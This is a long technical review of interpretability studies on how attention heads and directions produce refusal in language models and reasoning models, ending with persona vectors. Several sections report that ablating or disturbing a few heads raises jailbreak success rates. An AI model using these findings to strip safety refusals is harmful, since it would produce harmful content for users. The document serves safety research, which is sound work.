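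One experiment ablated a single attention head in Llama 2 and Vicuna for each harmful request in AdvBench, JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct, choosing the head that scored highest on that request. Making the head's attention uniform raised the average attack success rate from 0.04 to 0.64 in Llama 2 and from 0.27 to 0.55 in Vicuna. One head holds only about 0.006% of the model's parameters. These averages don't show that one particular head is responsible, because the ablated head could differ from one request to the next.

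### From one request to a whole dataset

To find heads that matter across requests, Zhou and colleagues recorded the top-layer activations for a set $Q$ of harmful requests and stacked them into a matrix $M$, with one row per request. Singular value decomposition, $M = U \Sigma V^{\top}$, breaks this matrix into patterns and ranks them by how much of the data they account for. Each column of $U$ gives the weight of every request in one pattern. The researchers took the first $R$ columns for the intact model and for the ablated one, and added up the angles between the two sets:

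$$\mathrm{Ships}(Q,h) = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \arccos \sigma_r$$

Here $\sigma_r$ is the cosine of the $r$-th angle, which equals 1 when the patterns coincide. A head scores zero if removing it leaves the patterns unchanged. This version of the score is also unsigned. A nonzero score means that removing the head changes how the model represents the requests, which does not necessarily bring the model closer to answering them.

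A search called Sahara (Safety Attention Head Attribution Algorithm) then uses the score to build a group of heads, starting with an empty group. At each step it tries adding each remaining head in turn, ablates each enlarged group, and keeps the head that gives the highest score. The researchers usually stopped at five heads or fewer, and their method took about six hours of processor time. Because the search adds one head at a time, it can miss redundant heads that matter only when removed together.

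Ablating only the top head for each dataset, by making its attention uniform, raised Llama 2's attack success rate (ASR) by 0.63 on MaliciousInstruct and by 0.58 on JailbreakBench. One fixed head can therefore produce most of the effect. Ablating three heads, which hold 0.018% of the parameters, gave an ASR of 0.72. Ablating larger groups gave a slightly lower ASR because the model began to write nonsense, which the study counts as a failed attack. Most of the 1,024 heads had a negligible effect when ablated alone.

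Earlier methods altered 3 to 5% of the parameters to reach an attack success rate (ASR) between 0.58 and 0.73. Comparing parameter counts makes the result look more targeted than it is, because a head's output feeds into every later layer, so changing very few parameters can alter most of the model's activations. The model still kept most of its general ability, with only slightly lower scores on five tests of reading and reasoning.

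### Removing heads by the dozen

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, instead chose heads by their output along the refusal direction. They tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 7B and Qwen2 7B on 50 requests from AdvBench. For each request, they ranked the heads by the size of their projection onto that direction at the last token, switched off the outputs of the top $n$, and had Llama Guard 3 judge the reply.

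Switching off a moderate number of heads made the models give many more harmful replies. In the published examples, each of the four models wrote a harmful reply with between 20 and 50 heads switched off. Even 50 heads are a small subset, as the study's title suggests. They make up about 5% of the heads in the three models with 1,024 and about 6% in Qwen2, which has 784.

The ranking uses the absolute size of the projection, so it can also select heads that work against refusal. Switching those off should make refusal stronger, so removing refusal might take fewer heads if the ranking kept the sign. The same heads often ranked near the top for different requests, and several were in Llama 2's top 50 for every request.

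With around 200 heads switched off, the replies became very short or incoherent. Qwen also began giving vague answers, usually apologising and asking what the user meant. These made up 0% of its replies with 50 heads switched off, 4% with 100, 36% with 150 and 46% with 200. Huang and colleagues warn that the vague answers probably reflect confusion rather than a return of safe behaviour.

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) searched for the heads and neurons behind refusal all at once. The method attaches an on/off switch to each head and neuron and adjusts the switches by gradient descent, with a penalty that favours small sets. Removing 3.03% of the heads (about 31 in a model with 1,024) and 0.79% of the neurons raised the ASR from 0.8% to 96.9%, and the model kept 92.1% of its general ability. The result can't show what removing the heads alone would do, because the neurons were removed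 at the same time.

### Removals that changed almost nothing

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that zeroing the heads of Qwen2.5 1.5B one at a time left refusal unchanged. It also reports that when removing more heads appeared to reduce refusal, the model was producing gibberish. In *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026), zeroing up to 20 selected heads at once flipped at most one refusal in each of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma.

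Tan's *Analysing the Refusal Circuit in Gemma 2b IT*, an informal study of the 18-layer model Gemma 2B, suggests why removing a few heads might do so little. Tan did the work as part of an application to a research training programme and describes the result as largely negative. The study was not peer reviewed. It used three pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as requests for a manual on assembling a bomb and a manual on assembling a table.

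The refusal signal on harmful prompts gradually diverged from the signal on harmless ones between layers 3 and 12. Many components contributed, especially the MLPs in layers 6 to 12. Replacing the output of any single attention or MLP block with its output from the harmless prompt had very little effect, but replacing whole groups of blocks had a much larger one.

Tan then examined the 48 heads in the middle layers and found eight that attended strongly from the last token to the word that made the request harmful or harmless. Copying these eight heads' outputs from the harmless prompts into the harmful ones moved the refusal score 90% of the way to its harmless value, and the model no longer refused any of the three harmful requests. Copying in the other direction moved the score 70% of the way to its harmful value, but made the model refuse only one of the three harmless requests.

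The finding did not hold on a larger and more varied set of harmful requests, where the same replacement still moved the refusal score but did not lower the refusal rate. A score based on the first token can therefore change a lot without changing how often the model refuses. Tan suggests that the eight heads are specific to one prompt format, in which the decisive word comes at the very end of the request. In other formats, the model may gather the same information with different heads. This is a reason to doubt any short list of heads tested on only one kind of prompt.

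### Why stopping a refusal takes more than starting one

If several heads carry the same signal, the model can lose some of them and still refuse. Suppose four heads each write 4 units along the refusal direction on a harmful request and nothing on a harmless one, and the model refuses whenever the total exceeds 6. With two of the heads removed, the total on a harmful request is 8, so the model still refuses.

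| Request and change | Total | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no change | 0 | Answer |
| Harmless, two heads patched in | 8 | Refusal |
| Harmful, no change | 16 | Refusal |
| Harmful, one head removed | 12 | Refusal |
| Harmful, two heads removed | 8 | Refusal |
| Harmful, three heads removed | 4 | Answer |

Like the six heads in Llama 2, the two patched heads are sufficient for refusal but not necessary. The model still refuses without them because the total on harmful prompts is well above the threshold, so explaining this doesn't require a special backup mechanism.

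In Tan's measurements of Gemma, the component along the refusal direction at the last token was about 4 on harmless requests and 11 on harmful ones. When Tan fixed it at various values, the model began to refuse clearly at around 6. Starting a refusal therefore required raising the component by about 2, while stopping one required lowering it by about 5. The threshold is approximate because Tan judged it by reading several replies. Harmful requests also had a higher refusal score than harmless ones at the same value, so this component alone does not determine whether the model refuses.

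A test that removes one head at a time can miss redundant heads. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) extends this point to automated circuit discovery. Most methods corrupt one part of a working run and look for a change, so they cannot fully recover parts that form an OR gate, where any one part is enough to produce the effect. A search that adjusts all the switches together, like Yu and colleagues', is more likely to find a redundant set.

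Redundancy among heads would explain why removing 20 might fail where removing 50 succeeds. Llama 3 was tested in both cases, although the researchers selected the heads differently.

### Self-repair

The example assumes that the remaining heads write the same amount as before, but they may write more. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers knocked out one attention layer during factual recall, another attention layer increased its effect. In the example, removing three heads cuts the total by 12 units, to 4. If later components restored a quarter of the loss, the total would be 7, and the model would still refuse.

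Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how common this is when a model loses one head while predicting ordinary text. They began with the head's direct effect, the amount that its output adds directly to the logit of the correct next token. They replaced that output with one from unrelated text and defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

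Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the actual change in the logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to zero but the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, which was usually partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it more than made up for the original loss, so the model predicted the token better without the head. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in the Hydra study at about 70%, which would leave about 30% of a head's effect visible.

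Part of the repair involves no other head. Removing a head tends to shorten the residual vector, so the final layer normalisation divides by a smaller number and everything left in the vector grows. If $S$ is the scaling factor before the ablation and $S'$ the factor after it, then with no other repair

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

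If the logit is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term adds 0.20 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across many layers, this mechanism offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect.

However, rescaling at the end of the network can't explain why a model keeps refusing. In models such as Llama, it multiplies all the logits by the same positive number, so it can't change whether "Sorry" or "Sure" ranks higher after an ablation. Repair can preserve a refusal only if heads or MLPs change their outputs.

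Rushing and Nanda call one such change anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 10 to a logit, and later neurons respond to its output by subtracting 7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 3. The head's overall contribution was 3 all along, even though most of its direct effect appears to have been repaired. In this case ablation measures the head's importance correctly, while the direct score exaggerates it.

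Rushing and Nanda also discuss a more speculative explanation, in which several heads can do the same task. The earliest one normally does it and writes a signal that the task is complete. If a researcher ablates that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the task. Refusal could work like this, but their experiments measured next-word prediction in ordinary text, so they provide no direct evidence about refusal.

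Tan looked for self-repair in refusal by removing the refusal direction from the residual stream at one layer. The direction reappeared in later layers, and it recovered more when removed earlier. When removed at layer 5, it returned almost to its original strength. Tan interpreted this as self-repair, but the direction would also return without self-repair. Most of the difference between harmful and harmless requests builds up between layers 3 and 12, so components after layer 5 could restore the direction by writing their usual amounts.

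Comparing two ablations would show whether a model still refuses because later components compensate for the removed heads (repair) or because the remaining components already contribute enough to cause refusal (redundancy). The researcher first removes the heads and lets the rest of the model respond, then removes the same heads while holding all later components at their normal outputs. Refusal in only the first test indicates repair, while refusal in both indicates redundancy.

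In refusal itself, repair seems to be incomplete, since the shared refusal signal stayed weaker after Son and colleagues removed five heads.

### Disturbing a head instead of removing it

Redundancy and self-repair explain why removals fail, but they make it harder to see how ablating one head in Llama 2 could succeed. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of their two ablations may help explain this. The table shows the change in Llama 2's ASR on JailbreakBench when heads are chosen once for the whole dataset or separately for each request.

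| Heads ablated | Dataset choice, uniform attention | Dataset choice, output scaled down | Choice per request, uniform attention | Choice per request, output scaled down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.58 | −0.01 | +0.62 | +0.03 |
| 2 | +0.65 | 0.00 | +0.46 | +0.18 |
| 3 | +0.68 | −0.01 | +0.39 | +0.41 |
| 4 | +0.62 | 0.00 | +0.52 | +0.45 |
| 5 | +0.63 | 0.00 | +0.52 | +0.44 |

With heads chosen for the dataset, uniform attention raised the ASR by about 0.6 to 0.7, while scaling down the output barely changed it. Results were similar on MaliciousInstruct, where uniform attention raised the ASR by 0.63 to 0.72 and scaling raised it by at most 0.03.

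Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads extract crucial information about harm, and that uniform attention prevents them from finding it. But scaling down a head's output also stops that information from reaching the rest of the model, so if refusal required it, scaling should have stopped refusals too. Zhou and colleagues suggest that redundant parameters may preserve a head's influence after scaling. This would explain why scaling fails to stop refusals, but the redundant parameters should then also make up for the information lost under uniform attention.

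A better explanation is that uniform attention makes the head write something to the residual stream that works against refusal. The head's OV circuit still works, but it now writes an average over all the tokens. In the example with four heads, suppose this average adds −8 along the refusal direction instead of the head's usual 4. The total then falls from 16 to 4, as it would if three heads were removed, and the model answers.

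Making a head's attention uniform could remove refusal even if the head played no part in refusal before. In Gemma, Tan found heads that mostly attend to the marker at the start of the text, which carries no information about the request, and interpreted them as inactive. Suppose such a head gives 95% of its attention to the marker and divides the rest equally among 19 other tokens, and its value vector for the marker is close to zero. Its output is then about 5% of the average value vector of those tokens. Uniform attention raises this to 95%, which makes the output 19 times as large. Zeroing the head would remove almost nothing, while uniform attention would add a large vector that later layers do not normally receive from it. Comparing the size of a safety head's output before and after the change would show whether this happens in Llama 2.

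Some of the evidence is less clear. The ten heads that ranked highest under uniform attention barely overlapped with the ten that ranked highest under scaling. If Zhou and colleagues tested each ablation on its own list, they were comparing different heads as well as different methods. The contrast was also weaker in Vicuna. On JailbreakBench, the average increase was 0.33 for uniform attention and 0.08 for scaling, but on MaliciousInstruct it was 0.11 for uniform attention and 0.13 for scaling.

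Scaling also worked fairly well when the researchers chose the heads for each request. Scaling three to five heads chosen this way raised Llama 2's ASR on JailbreakBench by more than 0.4. Removing a few heads can therefore matter for a particular request, even when no fixed list works for all of them. This may be because different requests depend on different heads. Selection may also contribute to the increase, because the method searches 1,024 heads for the ones that most change the model's prediction on the same request used in the test. Huang and colleagues also selected heads separately for each request, so their harmfulness rates may be higher than a fixed list of the same length would give.

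The choice of method may also explain why the studies found safety heads in different places. Huang and colleagues found them mainly in the middle and upper layers and noted that Sahara's were mainly in early layers. However, a re-run of Sahara in *ASGuard* (2025) also picked late heads. With projection onto the refusal direction, only heads that write directly along that direction can score high. Ships measures a head's total effect on the output, so it can also select an early head that disturbs everything after it.

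### How the prompt and the scoring affect the result

For their main results, Zhou and colleagues put each request after the label "Query" and asked for text after the label "Answer", instead of using Llama 2's own chat template. They did this to treat all models alike and to avoid effects that alignment training might have tied to particular markers. They also left out the system message, because it can instruct a model to be safe. With the official template and a short system message calling the model a helpful assistant, the unaltered model answered none of the harmful requests. Ablation with uniform attention raised the ASR to just over 0.3, about half the figure in their main results.

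The ablation still works on a model in its normal format, but much less well. The lower figure could come from the system message, the template or both. Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggest that models form much of the refusal signal at the template's last tokens, so the template is a plausible cause. With an unfamiliar label there instead, the signal may be weaker and easier to disrupt. Llama 2 still refused 96% of requests in the simple format before the ablation, but a refusal rate doesn't show how far the signal was above the threshold for refusal.

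Scoring errors could also make a model seem to refuse less often than it does. A damaged model may write nonsense, and a method that only looks for refusal phrases would count this as compliance. Zhou and colleagues used phrase matching but took precautions. They read some of the replies and extended their list of phrases to match the altered model's style. They also counted a reply as harmless if it repeated a string many times or was shorter than 32 tokens. Their list includes "However" and "illegal", so the method would miss some harmful replies that contain a warning. Damaged text is therefore unlikely to account for a rise from 0.04 to 0.64. Fluent text that avoids the question would still count as a successful attack, so the true rate of harmful answers could be lower.

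Another of their experiments shows that the effect extends beyond the opening words. They forced Llama 2's reply to begin with an agreement to help, then checked whether the model corrected itself. On AdvBench, the intact model went on to answer 35% of the requests. The model answered 68% when they made the safety head's attention uniform and 40% when they scaled down the head's output. Uniform attention therefore also weakens the model's ability to turn back from a harmful answer, while scaling again has little effect.

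Huang and colleagues avoid the same error by using a judge model. Incoherent text rarely contains usable harmful content, so damage to the model should lower their measured rate of harm. This makes the increase they found more convincing, but only a comparison with removing random heads would show how much of it depends on the ranking.

### Opposite results in the same model

Differences between models can't explain the whole conflict, because researchers have obtained both results in Llama 2 7B Chat. The model still refused after a 2023 experiment suppressed six heads and after another scaled down up to five heads chosen for a dataset. But it often answered when one head's attention was made uniform, and it gave harmful replies after losing dozens of heads at once. These results are compatible if refusal depends on many redundant heads and making attention uniform does more than remove a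 head's contribution. Enough of the signal would then survive the loss of a few heads, but not of dozens, and one badly disturbed head could override the rest.

Models probably differ in how much of the refusal signal they can lose and still refuse. Tan's figures suggest that the margin between the normal signal and the threshold matters, and this margin need not be the same in every model. Models may also divide the signal among heads differently, since Son and colleagues' head removals had a less clean effect in Gemma than in the other models.

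The evidence that disturbing one head is enough to stop a model refusing comes from Llama 2 and Vicuna, which share a pretrained network, so the head's importance could be an accident of how that network was trained. To test this, researchers would need to apply both ablations to the same fixed heads in several unrelated models, using each model's own template and a judge that reads the full replies. Applying uniform attention to random heads in the same layers would also show whether the selected heads have anything to do with safety, or whether disturbing almost any early head can have the same effect.

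## Refusal heads in models that reason before answering

When a model reasons before it answers, the first word of the reply depends on the vector at the marker that closes the reasoning. This marker can come thousands of tokens after the request. Heads at that position can attend to the request, the template and the reasoning, which might contain a warning that the request is harmful or a plan for carrying it out.

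Users can turn reasoning off in Qwen3, a family of open models, so the same network can be compared with and without it. When reasoning is off, the template supplies an empty reasoning block, and the model has learned to answer directly after it (*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, 2026). *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured the attack success rate (ASR) in both modes on HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

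| Model | ASR with reasoning (%) | ASR without reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 22.9 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 15.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 23.1 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 14.1 | 7.4 |

Reasoning made all four models less safe. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found the same tendency on four other sets of harmful requests, but only when no attack was used. When an attacker supplied the opening words of the reply, reasoning tended to make the models safer.

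### The refusal cliff

A reasoning model that gives a harmful answer may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it and answered anyway. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied ten models in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* to find out which. Five had learned to reason through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and five through distillation, which trains a model on reasoning text written by a stronger one.

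The researchers trained a probe on last-layer activations at the final token before the answer. It is a logistic regression that estimates the probability of a refusal from an activation $x$:

$$P(\text{refusal}) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The positive examples were harmful requests from AdvBench that the model had refused, and the negative examples were harmless requests with helpful answers. With 256 examples, the probe reached over 95% accuracy on validation data. The researchers then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning, and called its output the refusal score.

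On harmful requests, the score in poorly aligned models rose gradually, then levelled off about as high as in well-aligned models of the same family. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens (the closing marker and the line breaks around it), a drop that Yin and colleagues call the refusal cliff. The cliff was larger in deeper layers. Well-aligned models, including Phi and Qwen3 reasoning models, had little or no cliff, and their scores sometimes rose at the end. When the researchers cut the reasoning short by inserting the closing marker early, the cliff shrank and the models refused more often.

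Yin and colleagues conclude that the models intend to refuse during the reasoning and that something suppresses this intention at the end. The probe only partly supports the first claim. Its training data contained no harmful requests that the model had answered, so it could have learned to detect harm instead of refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harm and refusal separately, so a high score midway through the reasoning may mean only that the model has detected a harmful topic.

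The probe was also trained on a single position, so its scores at other positions may not mean the same thing, and a change of position alone could produce a drop. This is less likely to explain the whole cliff, because the well-aligned models end their reasoning in a similar way without a cliff.

A behavioural result from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, resembles the cliff. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gave the model 100 tasks involving a conflict of values and instructed it to leave the values concern out. The model raised the concern in its reasoning in 83 cases and dropped it every time, but it had been told to drop it.

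Reasoning can also weaken refusal without a sudden drop. According to *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), models trained to reason on harmless tasks can come to represent a request as less harmful while they reason about it. This removes some of the basis for refusal before the model reaches the marker that ends its reasoning.

### Refusal suppression heads

Like the post-instruction tokens, the tokens at the end of the reasoning are the same for every request, but the cliff appears only on harmful ones, so attention heads must bring in something from earlier text that causes it. To find these heads, Yin and colleagues fed each head's output to the probe on its own:

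$$s^{l,h} = w \cdot a^{l,h}_{\text{end}} + b$$

The vector $a^{l,h}_{\text{end}}$ is what head $h$ of layer $l$ writes at the position of the cliff. Because $b$ is the same for every head, the ranking depends only on how far each output extends in the direction of the probe's weights. A few heads, scattered through the deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal. The researchers named them refusal suppression heads.

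The researchers then ablated these heads by scaling their outputs down to zero. They also rescaled the result to keep its length stable, which helps prevent the model from writing nonsense. Ablating 10% of the heads more than doubled the refusal score. Ablating 3%, about 31 heads in R1-Distill-Llama 8B and 24 in R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, brought the attack success rate below 10%. The unaltered models had rates of 32.0% and 31.2%, respectively, on JailbreakBench.

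These ablations are meant to lower the ASR, but damaging the model could also lower it, because a judge can label incoherent text safe. Yin and colleagues limited this risk by generating replies with only 1% or 3% of the heads ablated, since ablating more can make the text incoherent. But they report no comparison with ablating random heads and no test on harmless requests, so the altered models may refuse more requests of every kind.

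The researchers concede that the ablations may not convince some readers, and that doubt is reasonable. One activation can serve several tasks, so removing a head may harm unrelated abilities. Self-repair, in which other parts of the model compensate for the removed head, may also limit the effect. Ablation is impractical as a safety measure because developers would have to modify the software that runs the model. The study left MLPs largely unexamined.

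### Choosing training examples by the cliff

Yin and colleagues therefore used the cliff to choose data for safety training. For each example, they subtracted the final refusal score $I'$ from the highest score during the reasoning, $I$:

$$\mathrm{MS} = I - I'$$

The selection method, Cliff-as-a-Judge, uses a misalignment score (MS). A request whose refusal score falls from 0.9 to 0.1 has an MS of 0.8 and is a strong candidate. A request whose refusal score never rises above 0.2 can have an MS of at most 0.2, even if the model answers it harmfully. The method therefore favours requests that the model registers as harmful but answers anyway over those whose harm it never registers.

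The training examples came from WildJailbreak, which contains both plain harmful requests and requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. The table gives results for R1-Distill-Llama 8B first, then R1-Distill-Qwen 7B. MMLU-Pro is a test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Training examples | Number | JailbreakBench ASR (%) | WildJailbreak ASR (%) | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0, 31.2 | 19.0, 38.0 | 42.7, 45.4 |
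| Full set | 40,000 | 2.5, 1.0 | 2.0, 1.0 | 40.7, 42.9 |
| Chosen by keyword rules | 21,600 | 1.0, 2.5 | 5.2, 2.4 | 40.8, 43.4 |
| Chosen by a judge model | 5,600 | 4.0, 1.5 | 6.5, 1.8 | 40.8, 43.7 |
| Chosen by the cliff | 700 | 5.0, 3.0 | 6.0, 6.0 | 41.7, 44.7 |

Training on the 700 examples achieved most of the safety gain with under 2% of the data, and the models lost less accuracy on MMLU-Pro. However, the table has no row for 700 examples chosen at random, so it is unclear whether using the cliff to select examples finds especially useful ones or whether any small set would do. Shorter training alone might also explain the smaller loss of accuracy.

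Other small training sets can also work. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety examples selected without using the cliff. Training on STAR-1 reduced the ASR on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, from 37.3% to 0.3% in the same Llama model and from 49.2% to 0.2% in the Qwen model. But over-refusal on XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous, rose from 5.2% to 25.2% in the Llama model and from 13.2% to 41.6% in the Qwen model. Over-refusal could also have risen in Yin and colleagues' models without showing in their results.

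### Heads that attend to an empty reasoning block

Yan and colleagues asked why Qwen3 4B refuses more often when its reasoning block is empty. They computed two difference-in-means directions, one between harmful and harmless requests and the other between harmful requests the model refused and harmful requests it answered. Because both groups in the second comparison are harmful, it isolates refusal better than the probe that revealed the cliff.

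Harmful and harmless requests were clearly separable with and without reasoning. Refused and answered requests were separable only without reasoning, especially at the marker that ends the user's turn and, in later layers, inside the empty block. With reasoning on, refused and answered requests overlapped when the researchers averaged over the reasoning tokens. The model still represented harm while it reasoned, but that representation did not indicate whether it would refuse.

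The researchers then looked for heads that used the empty block by finding the token each head attended to most when the model produced its first new token. In one example, a head attended mostly to the word "assistant" in the header when reasoning was on, and to the blank text inside the empty block when it was off. Heads with this shift were concentrated in the lower layers. Yan and colleagues call them refusal attention heads and propose that they support refusal by drawing attention away from reasoning that would justify an answer.

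The shift alone is weak evidence for this. With reasoning on, there is no empty block to attend to, and the first new token starts the reasoning instead of the answer. A head that always attends to nearby template tokens would show the same shift even if it had no role in refusal.

The ablation provides better evidence. With reasoning off, the researchers removed the outputs of the selected heads and compared the result with removing the same number of random heads in each layer. Removing the selected heads lowered the refusal signal inside the empty block more than removing random ones. However, this result is based on probe scores and does not show how many more harmful requests the model would answer.

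Fine-tuning weakened the refusal signal available to these heads but hardly changed where they attended. After the researchers trained Qwen3 4B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average refusal signal at the blank text in the later layers fell from 0.336 to 0.188. The share of requests on which the most frequently shifting heads still moved their attention to the block fell by only 0.8%, so an attention map would not have shown the weaker signal.

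### Suppressing and sustaining refusal

| | Refusal suppression heads | Heads attending to the empty block |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Yin and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
| Models | Poorly aligned reasoning models, including two distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 4B |
| Text before the answer | Long reasoning | Empty reasoning block |
| Main location | Deeper layers | Lower layers |
| Basis for selection | What the head writes | Where the head looks |
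| Effect of ablation | More refusal, in probe scores and replies | Less refusal, in probe scores |
| Comparison with random heads | None reported | Yes |

The findings are compatible because a network can contain heads that push towards refusal and others that push against it, and removing each kind should have opposite effects. Both studies also found more refusals when the model reasoned less. One possible explanation for both results is that heads near the closing marker collect information from the text before it. If the reasoning block is empty, most of that text is the request and the template, which favour refusal, but if the block contains a long plan for answering, other heads may bring in signals that favour compliance.

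Nobody has shown that this happens in a single model. Yin and colleagues found little or no cliff in Qwen3 reasoning models, among others, so the two groups of heads may not occur together. The difference in depth is also hard to interpret, because scoring heads by what they write directly tends to pick late ones, while scoring them by attention does not.

### Earlier and later points of failure

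Three studies from 2026 followed refusal through the reasoning, but none tested the suppression heads. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 7B Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS 20B. They trained a probe on the last-layer activation at the first reasoning token to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. Given a random pair of requests, one refused and one answered, the probe rated the refused one more likely to be refused 84 to 95% of the time. A probe given only the text of that token did little better than chance.

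The gap between requests the model eventually refused and those it eventually answered was wide at the first token, narrowed during the reasoning and widened again at the end. This pattern could fit the refusal cliff. If all harmful requests score high midway through the reasoning, the two groups will look alike there, then separate when the score falls for the requests the model goes on to answer.

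To test whether the reasoning still affects the outcome, Ri and colleagues kept the first part of a reasoning text fixed and sampled eight continuations. They measured the spread as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of continuations that end in refusal. The spread is 0 when all continuations agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average spread was already below 0.2 with only the first 20% of the reasoning fixed. A constant split of 95 to 5 would give about 0.2.

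The outcome is therefore usually predictable long before the closing marker. But many requests may be so clear-cut that the model treats them the same way every time, whatever it writes. Late heads could also still help produce an outcome that was likely from the start.

*First Token Matters* places the failure at the start of the reasoning. It studies the two distilled models that Yin and colleagues fine-tuned and a 14B one. Yang, Yu and colleagues used EAP-IG to find safety heads in ordinary chat models from the same families, then combined the heads' outputs into one refusal vector per layer. The reasoning models' projections onto these vectors were similar to the chat models' while they read a harmful request, but fell sharply at the first generated token. The gap between the two kinds of model widened by 189% of the average projection size for the Llama 8B pair and by 100% for Qwen 14B,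 but only by 20% for Qwen 7B.

Forcing the reasoning to begin with a single safety-related word cut the attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 37.4% to 4.5% in the Llama 8B model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in Qwen 7B, so the opening has a large causal effect. The reasoning models nearly always began with a word such as "Okay", even when they went on to refuse, while a chat model that refuses starts its refusal with the first token. Part of the gap between the two kinds of model may only reflect this difference in what they are writing at that point.

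The written reasoning itself also influences whether the model refuses. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered R1-Distill-Llama 8B away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. The steered model answered 39% of them with its original reasoning left in place, 70% with the reasoning removed, and 94% when it wrote new reasoning under steering. When the researchers turned steering off but kept the new reasoning, the model still answered 48%. Heads at the end of the reasoning can evidently pick up a signal for or against refusal from the text, even after steering stops.

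Removing the reasoning made refusal easier to overcome in this experiment, but Yin and colleagues found that cutting it short led to more refusals. The choice of requests may explain the difference. Yang, Meier and colleagues used only requests that the model refused, so its original reasoning probably supported refusal. Yin and colleagues' tests included many requests that the model would have answered.

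However, the baselines differ more than expected. The 100 requests came from JailbreakBench, and the unaltered model refused all of them. For the same model and benchmark, Yin and colleagues measured an ASR of 32%, and *First Token Matters* reports 45%. Differences in prompts, sampling or scoring may explain the gap. Phrase matching is especially unreliable for reasoning models. On 50 replies that Yang, Meier and colleagues labelled by hand, it recognised only 36% of the refusals, while a judge model recognised 84%.

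## The heads that set persona and style

Researchers looking for refusal heads compare different requests. To find the heads behind a persona, they can keep the questions the same and change only the system message, so that the model answers each question once in character and once plainly.

### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced this method in 2025 and called its result a persona vector. It uses five pairs of system messages for each trait, with one message in each pair asking for the trait and the other asking the model to avoid it. For humour, Izawa and colleagues use a pair that contrasts a stand-up comedian with a professional assistant. The model answers 20 questions under each of the ten messages, which gives 200 replies. A judge model then discards replies that lack the intended trait or make no sense, as Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) explain in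 *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. The persona vector at a given layer is the difference-in-means between the remaining in-character replies and the remaining plain ones.

A persona vector comes from activations averaged over all the tokens of the reply, whereas Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction from activations before the reply began. The persona vector therefore also reflects text the model has already written in character. If the funny replies are longer or contain more exclamation marks, the vector will include those differences too.

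Adding the vector strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes using persona vectors to monitor a model and to counteract traits that fine-tuning accidentally introduced.

Models seem to acquire these directions long before post-training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits from pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the finished chat model, although their cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. The humour vector appeared much later than the evil vector. Supervised fine-tuning made the model harder to steer towards rudeness, and preference optimisation did the same for evil and sycophancy.

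Persona vectors work better for some traits than for others. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested them on 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b. Steering most changed traits the models don't normally show, such as hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy. It hardly changed nine traits related to completing tasks, such as resourcefulness, which both models already showed strongly. Part of this contrast comes from the scale, because a trait that scores 90 out of 100 without steering has little room to rise.

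### What strong steering does to the text

Izawa and colleagues added persona vectors to the residual stream of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with increasing coefficients. GPT-4.1-mini gave each reply separate scores from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The table shows the scores of individual replies from Qwen, whose system message had already asked for the persona.

| Coefficient | Humorous: trait | Humorous: coherence | Loser: trait | Loser: coherence |
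|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 | 53.8 | 89.5 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | 90.1 | 58.8 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 | 94.9 | 52.8 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | 95.8 | 37.1 |

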